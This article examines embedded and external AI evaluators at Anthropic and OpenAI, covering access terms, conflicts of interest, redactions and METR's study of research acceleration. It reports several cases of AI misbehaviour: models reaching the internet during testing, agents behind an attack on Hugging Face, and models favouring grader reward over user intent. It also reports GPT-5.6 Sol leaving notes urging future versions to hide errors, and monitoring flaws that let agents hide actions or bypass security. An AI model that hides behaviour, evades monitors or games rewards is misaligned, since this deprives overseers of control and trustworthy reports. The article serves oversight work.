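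After finding this case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was much more thorough than the July search, but Anthropic chose the criteria and used its own model for the review. METR could test both the scan and Claude's review by planting known incidents among the transcripts.

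Investigators also need to look at the causes. On 31 August, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to a critic whose complaints Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic had earlier told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the misconfigured test environment was to blame and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. Closing the internet connection would be enough if the environment was the whole problem, but if the models had learned to put the task above everything else, Anthropic would also need to change their training, and METR would need training records to tell whether it had changed the right thing.

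METR's agreement with Anthropic had an initial term of eight weeks and could be extended, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to both organisations. An eight-week term starting in early September would have ended in early November. METR's list of publications on 23 November included no report on the incidents.

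## Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting material METR had requested. An embedded evaluator can do some of that searching itself, because its staff work in the developer's offices with access to at least some internal records. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such programmes in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave one evaluator broad access, while OpenAI gave four evaluators much narrower assignments.

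### What embedding adds to a review

Outside testers have usually tested nearly finished models. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that by default it gave them models meant for the public or for use in products, and that it gave deeper access when a test required it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover every internal use of a model, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

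Embedded evaluators can follow training as it happens. In announcing its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research cites earlier joint work which found that during reinforcement learning, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for. A tester with only the finished model might notice this tendency but couldn't tell when it began. An evaluator with a series of checkpoints can find when it appeared and look up what training was rewarding at that point. The company may then still have time to change the training.

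Evaluators inside the company can also choose more of what they look at. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones, and worked from transcripts that OpenAI had picked. An evaluator with months of access and a search tool can follow an odd result into files that nobody thought to hand over, and may be able to draw their own random sample of transcripts.

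Employees can tell evaluators about problems that nobody outside would think to ask about, as OpenAI's researchers did when they told METR about the earlier message boards. An evaluator who shares an office with the staff has more chances to hear about such problems. One who can read the company's Slack can also see what employees were worried about at the time, before an incident changed how they remembered it.

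In an early trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

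OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The company says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. They had tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. The findings are therefore good evidence that two outsiders could, in three weeks, find flaws the company had missed, but little evidence of how well the monitoring worked by the time the summary was published.

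### The September pledges and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. The essay also called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of their work and for governments to cooperate. Those proposals depend on others agreeing, but a company can let evaluators in on its own, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would too, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, Boise State Public Radio reports.

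On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories promised to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and its commitment is much weaker than Altman's, since a company could keep it without giving an evaluator a desk, a login or permission to talk to staff.

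The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI announced its evaluators and said their work supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI plausibly met those commitments, but he noticed that the announcement left out Altman's pledge and took this as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

Google, Meta and xAI have made less specific commitments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a mid-October summary of TechCrunch's reporting, lists all three as signatories of the accord. The only embedded evaluators it describes are at Anthropic, though it also reports OpenAI's promise to follow. Google and Meta had given METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year, but xAI was not among the four participants that METR named. A month-long study of this kind can reveal a lot about a company's controls,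 but it doesn't enable evaluators to notice a new problem during training.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic described its arrangements on 15 October. It wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets about computing power and training. It chose instead to show evaluators more and let them report their conclusions. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

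It plans to do this through three tiers of access. According to Reuters, evaluators at the lowest tier do narrowly defined investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier offers access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights. In October, METR was the only evaluator at the top tier.

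Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of whether models behave as intended. It was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which had first-hand experience of misbehaving AI agents.

A narrow assignment can suit a specialist. SecureBio can judge an argument about pathogens without seeing how Anthropic trains its models, although it may need test transcripts that the chapter only summarises. A narrow assignment becomes a problem when an important fact falls just outside it, such as where the company had switched off its bioweapon classifiers. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review, and it would be sensible to let SecureBio request operating records before then.

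METR's team has much more freedom. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This helps because engineers often avoid conversations they aren't sure are allowed.

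The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Without customer data, METR can still study how models behave inside the company, but it can't check how often customers misuse them. The restriction on architecture could be more serious. Anthropic relies partly on a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, and a new architecture might let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. METR could test for signs of this but would probably need Anthropic to explain the cause.

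Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he thinks the comparison works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures that took decades to develop. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says, and he expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents.

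Krell is right that the team can't read everything, since Anthropic has hundreds of millions of transcripts. METR's staff will have to rely on automated searches, some of them run with company tools. But they don't need to read everything to find a serious problem. Two researchers found several at OpenAI in three weeks because they could read the monitoring system's code. Being small is a much bigger handicap when a team wants to report that it found nothing, since it will have left most of the company unexamined.

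Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests are harder to produce inside a company, because outsiders can't rerun a search of Anthropic's private records. METR could still write down its methods so that a later team with the same access can tell whether a problem has gone away.

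### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme on 16 November. It named four evaluators and gave each a different assignment. ITPro reported that California sued the company around the time of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

| Evaluator | Question | Materials | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
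| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of training changes, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Four months |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run | No length reported |
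| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward? | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal signals reveal about problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No length reported |

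METR has the most freedom within its assignment. It can set its own priorities, search the records, run experiments to draw out bad behaviour, and use the results to decide what to try next. But OpenAI chose which training run METR would study. The largest run is a sensible place to start because new abilities are likely to appear there, but finding no problems in it would not be evidence about the company's other models or how employees use them. It also would not explain most of the incidents California alleges.

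In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. According to Mother Jones, METR had written that evaluators would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring system, which could let METR verify the fixes from the summer.

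Transluce will examine the tests as well as the models. This is useful because developers cite good results on alignment tests as evidence that a model is safe, and METR has repeatedly questioned whether Anthropic's tests are sensitive enough. Transluce can use some of its own tools and evaluations on the available models, including at least one that is for internal use only. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

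The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, which is a short time for this work, especially with the holidays in the middle. It should be able to find particular weaknesses in the tests, but it will have trouble establishing that the whole set is good enough. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but they have not settled the details.

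Goodfire's assignment differs most from an outside review because it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, will monitor training runs and work on fixing unwanted behaviour. This may do more to make the models safer than another critical report would, and Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

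### Apollo's pilot at OpenAI

Apollo's agreement shows in more detail how an embedded assessment works. The six-person team will investigate subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. They will work in two stages and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
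3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can disprove any of these claims with one good counterexample, but supporting them will be much harder. The claim about internal use also depends on the claim about detection, since clean monitoring records are weak evidence if the monitors miss most attempts. Apollo could measure how many the monitors miss by planting examples of subversive reasoning.

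Evaluators already have a reason to look closely at training. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To find out why, an evaluator would want to know which attempts contained such notes and whether those attempts received higher rewards than similar ones without notes. Apollo's agreement covers the kinds of access this would require: relevant code and datasets, results of reinforcement learning runs with rewards and whatever reasoning is available, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints.

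Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits it to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is good but hard to enforce, because a record of what training rewarded can be both a trade secret and embarrassing. Apollo can at least explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions.

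### Which employees an evaluator may speak to

Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but may speak only to those OpenAI has selected. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently.

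A company has legitimate reasons to control these conversations. An engineer may not know which facts an evaluator is allowed to hear, and the evaluator may later work for a rival. The list can also save time by directing the team to the people who know most about a training run. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who haven't been approved.

The list depends on someone already knowing who has something important to say. If an employee who wasn't on it wanted to tell Apollo about another case like the one that nobody at OpenAI escalated in May, OpenAI would learn who they were before Apollo learned what had happened. Employees who think their manager ignored a warning are the most likely to be put off by this.

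A confidential channel would solve much of this problem. For example, employees could take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, which could pass them on to evaluators without naming the source. Evaluators would still have to find evidence for what they heard, so one mistaken or disgruntled employee couldn't determine their conclusions.

The other evaluators at OpenAI face restrictions too. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to really be allowed to talk to employees.

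### The October dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October made such conversations look riskier. The company says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Two of them say they were dismissed because of how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

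Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI must be able to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, and people who work with evaluators handle many secrets. But if the former employees are right, the company punished people for doing what embedding evaluators requires. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of leaving AI companies to police themselves.

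Even without settling the dispute, OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing a short rule, with examples, about what employees may tell evaluators. Staff could then speak without guessing whether they were risking their jobs, and outsiders could more easily judge any later dismissal.

### How the terms compare with employee-level access

No ordinary employee can see everything in a company, so "employee-level access" means little unless the company specifies which employees. Anthropic compared METR's access to that of its own risk assessment teams. Apart from the excluded categories, METR's terms come close to this standard, and METR can choose its own questions. Unlike METR, however, a risk assessor at Anthropic could presumably learn about a model's architecture if the work required it.

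OpenAI's terms fall far short of this. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and it has little reason to understate what it received. Apollo has no access to Slack and needs permission for conversations that an employee could have informally. Korbak called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

Mowshowitz is more positive about the programme. He thinks OpenAI picked good evaluators and valuable questions, and points out that nobody forced it to, but he agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. Four teams with different expertise may also find problems that a single generalist team would miss.

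OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. There was no established standard for this work, but METR had published proposals in October that included private interviews with staff, and Transluce plans to report its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' operating conditions. OpenAI could also draw on Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced a month earlier. The lack of a standard is a reason to try different methods, but it doesn't explain why a company that promised employee-like access can't let evaluators talk to any employee who is willing.

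The promise to deepen access is more persuasive, because the first phase is a pilot and Transluce already expects broader terms in 2027. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by saying which restrictions it intends to lift and when.

### Where the work stood in early December

The dispute over Apollo's access had become more serious by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." In November, Apollo had called the pilot an ambitious first step but also said its terms fell short of Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

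If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't do most of what OpenAI announced. Records from one part of a model's training can show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether another part did, or whether models attempted subversion while employees were using them. Researchers at Nightingale said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

Apollo's reports were not out yet, and Transluce was not due to start its six weeks until that month. METR's November review of automated research at Anthropic can't show how much employee-like access adds, because METR began that work two months before the company announced the new terms. The summer test of OpenAI's monitoring remains the clearest published example of what evaluators can find from inside a company, though the evaluators in that test had more access to OpenAI's code than to its staff.

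## Who chooses and pays evaluators, and who decides what they publish

OpenAI chose Apollo for its pilot and then, according to Apollo, narrowed what the team could examine. A developer that chooses and pays the evaluator and controls what it publishes can also influence an evaluation without falsifying anything. It might pick a lenient evaluator, make a strict one worry about losing the next contract, or remove the evidence most likely to alarm readers.

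### Choosing the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts told Reuters that this makes evaluators' independence a concern. The choice matters because competent evaluators can honestly disagree. If five evaluators estimated the same risk and their estimates varied by chance in a normal distribution, the lowest would on average be about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. A company that could always pick the most lenient evaluator would therefore get a reassuring report even if every evaluator was honest. In practice, a company knows only the evaluators' reputations when it chooses, so the effect is smaller.

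Anthropic doesn't appear to have sought lenient evaluators so far. METR repeatedly criticised its risk reports and still received the widest access of any evaluator. But METR knows Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and "know that it comes at a cost."

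METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a similar pressure in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter if the investigators hadn't needed OpenAI's goodwill.

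In its October statement, Anthropic listed independence among the things it looks for in an evaluator. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Share ownership is easy to rule out, but operational independence is much harder for an embedded team, because it works on the company's laptops and can do nothing if the company turns off its access.

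### Money and other business

METR comes closest to financial independence. It states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks. Donors fund it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. For its autumn study of research at Anthropic, METR supplied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

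Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given METR free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. The free credits that thieves used up in March were worth about $600,000, so such gifts can be large. A developer could hurt METR by withdrawing them, though less than it could hurt an evaluator that relied on it to pay salaries. Donors may also be biased, since people who fund an organisation that studies catastrophic risk probably worry about that risk already. However, METR has agreed with Anthropic every time that the overall risk was low.

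Faculty has a much closer relationship with Anthropic through its owner, Accenture. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator on 18 September and will pay for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group built around Claude and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model (Anthropic, 2025).

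The joint business probably creates a bigger conflict than the fee. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but it also sells clients services built on Claude, and a finding that Claude deceives users could make those services harder to sell. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" because evaluators are only useful if people trust what they report. Separating Faculty's evaluators from the staff who sell Claude would help, but both groups would still work for the same owner.

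In an open letter published in September, a group of evaluators argued against such arrangements. According to Tom's Guide, they wrote that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers signed the letter, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter also called for evaluators to control their own findings, get broad access and be protected from retaliation. METR meets the letter's standard on outside business, but Accenture doesn't. Some of the evaluators who would benefit from this rule compete with Accenture, but the rule is still sensible.

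Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. When it announced the Accenture work, it said that a pooled fund or governments should pay for evaluations, and that it was paying directly because neither source of funding existed yet. It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. In a pooled fund, every developer could pay a fixed share and an independent board could assign the evaluators. A developer that disliked a report then couldn't cancel the evaluator's contract. The fund would help less if developers appointed the board, since they could still favour evaluators who caused little trouble.

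OpenAI compensates outside assessors with a mix of direct payment and API credits. For the Apollo pilot, it is also providing the tools and computing power for independent tests. Credits create less of a conflict than cash if the evaluator can spend them only on testing OpenAI's models. Cash can create a conflict even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because a small organisation may need the next contract. OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. A useful disclosure would include how much OpenAI paid and what share of the evaluator's income this was.

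### Bank examiners and company auditors

Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank inspectors fails when it comes to who controls them. Bank inspectors work for a regulator. Many US banks pay fees towards the cost of inspections, but they can't choose or dismiss their inspectors, and the regulator can order a bank to change its practices. By contrast, Anthropic invited METR, which can only recommend changes.

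METR can publish its conclusions, whereas bank supervisors keep most of what they find at individual banks confidential. Copying bank supervision would therefore give AI inspectors more power but might leave the public knowing less.

Company auditors are a closer match, because companies pay them too. Auditors have some protection from their clients, since the law requires listed companies to have an audit and published standards set out what the auditor must check. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit. It put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts are under review. Accenture runs a joint business with Anthropic, which an accounting firm could not normally do with a company it audits.

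In the autumn of 2026, AI evaluators had no standards comparable to those for auditors of listed companies. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in which evaluators work without a uniform set of rules. AI companies could adopt some of the auditors' rules without waiting for a law. Independent directors could choose the evaluators, and the company could publish what it pays them, as listed companies already do for their auditors.

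### From company approval to free publication

Developers have used several kinds of publication terms, from a complete veto to no control at all. The table puts the strictest first.

| Terms | What the company controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Company approval | Whether the report appears | SecureBio and others in Anthropic's lowest tier; some of METR's earlier evaluations |
| Confidentiality clause | Which confidential facts appear | A contract seen by Reuters |
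| Redaction that the evaluator may not disclose | Which facts appear, without readers knowing that any are missing | No clear case; METR's *Frontier Risk Report* came closest |
| Redaction that the evaluator may disclose and dispute | Which facts appear, but readers learn that some are missing | METR's embedded work at Anthropic; Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, on somewhat different terms |
| Free publication | Nothing | Studies of public models without an agreement |

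A company with approval rights doesn't always use them to hide bad news. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication, and Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that METR had removed details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight. That is fair, but a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model needs robust formal oversight.

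A confidentiality clause can restrict publication nearly as much as a veto. The contract Reuters saw can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause has little effect on an evaluator who tests a public model, but for one who works inside the company, nearly everything worth reporting could count as confidential.

When a company can remove facts and the evaluator can't disclose the removal, readers may mistake an incomplete argument for a complete one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* carried some of this risk because it mentioned only the most relevant redactions. But the companies couldn't veto the report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

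Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team are looser. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

SecureBio still needs permission to publish, but Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader publication rights after the current review. This creates an awkward incentive, because SecureBio may hope that a review Anthropic likes will earn it those rights.

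Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, one on what training rewarded and another on tests, internal use and whether safeguards would detect subversion. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A report could therefore state a conclusion with little or none of its evidence, but Apollo may explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it.

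Companies can also influence how the unredacted text is written. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But a list of redactions wouldn't show whether a serious problem had been moved from the first page to the tenth. Evaluators could address this by publishing the company's comments with their own replies.

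METR and Redwood also published only a summary of their summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system. That is easier to justify, because a full account of the weaknesses could have helped someone exploit them, though this reason no longer applies once OpenAI has fixed them.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitor was off for a week during training. If Apollo has monitoring records that show a gap, it can report the gap. If it doesn't have the records, it must ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

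There are good reasons for the rule. The engineer may have misremembered the dates or confused two monitors, and publishing a rumour as a finding would be unfair to OpenAI. An attestation is also more valuable than a casual interview answer because it commits the company to a statement that someone may later prove false.

OpenAI can attest to the facts that help it and decline to attest to the rest. Readers learn little from a refusal unless they know what OpenAI was asked to confirm, such as whether a safety monitor was running throughout training. To request an attestation, Apollo must also reveal roughly what it has heard, and OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. It would be better to let Apollo publish what several employees independently told it, labelled as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's reply beside it.

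### The October negotiations

Both companies had promised evaluators more freedom than they first offered in negotiations, according to Reuters. In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control. The companies were concerned that reports could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

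Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

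Neither reply fully contradicts Reuters. Anthropic objected to the description of "all" its discussions but confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new firms. OpenAI's denial covers the full text but does not address how much control it wanted over particular passages. The sources were anonymous, though, and may have had an interest in pressuring the companies before the talks ended.

Anthropic argues that it should approve new firms' reports before publication because reviewers need time to learn how its models operate. An inexperienced reviewer might well misread a test or publish something sensitive by mistake. But Anthropic could redact sensitive material and correct errors in a public reply, so it doesn't need a veto for either problem.

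On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto METR's findings. The talks had produced a result that favoured METR, though not necessarily other evaluators.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

Even when evaluators can disclose that a developer redacted their report, readers can be left with little evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best example. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, as long as METR could tell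 readers about the redactions.

METR interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff on agreed subjects, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. It also saw test scores for unreleased models, computing figures, headcounts, internal surveys, code output, spending on AI agents and Anthropic's own analyses. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. METR believed that the two employees who helped it most were Anthropic's leading experts on measuring the acceleration of AI R&D. Their help made the work better informed, but it also meant that METR relied heavily on employees of the company it was assessing.

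METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate is a judgement based on all the evidence, and some team members disagreed with each other about it.

The main public evidence is narrower. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one number, using its own version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, this number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

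The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of error in the estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices in the analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The 1.4 lies outside the interval, so the choice of models can matter more than random variation in the scores.

One possible explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Suppose it shows Anthropic's models gaining 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 now, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier gain was really 13.5 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.4. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do.

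METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add together, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it called its 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

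Employees reported much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain did not speed up the company's overall work, perhaps because AI helps with only part of it. But they may have overestimated the gain. METR considered the answers hard to interpret, and some came from informal polls on Slack.

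### What a reader can check

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the public version includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can check some of METR's main findings much better than others.

| Finding | What readers can see | What they must take on trust |
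|---|---|---|
| Test scores are rising nearly twice as fast | The estimate, its interval and the results of other analyses | Scores for unreleased models, which outsiders can't test |
| Staff say AI makes them far more productive | Average answers from polls and interviews | How well the answers match actual output |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | METR's rough estimate and general reasons | Details of what is driving the speedup |
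| No major bottleneck was evident for the next 12 months | The conclusion, and METR's warning that its view changed several times | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Outsiders can test Anthropic's public models, but those tests don't settle even the first finding. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos generation, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on internal models.

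The finding about bottlenecks is the hardest to check and perhaps the most important. If Anthropic is about to run short of data or of computing power for experiments, the acceleration might soon end. Otherwise, AI could speed up research further, and the resulting models could speed it up again. Readers can see METR's conclusion that there was no bottleneck, but not the analysis they would need to check it for mistakes.

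Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question. According to NDTV, Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

### Whether the redactions were justified

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them more fully in a post quoted by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would show rivals how to go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

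The argument that disclosure would give competitors a roadmap is strong for techniques. If a way of using AI agents doubled the pace of research, a description of it could help every competitor do the same. The argument is weaker for estimates of the pace, since Anthropic had already let METR publish the main one. Commercial and safety concerns favour withholding much of the same information, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have disclosed if only safety mattered.

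Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the opposing case in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists would have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on difficult questions of interpretation and tell which evaluators were competent. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra adds that companies learn safety methods from each other mainly through what they publish.

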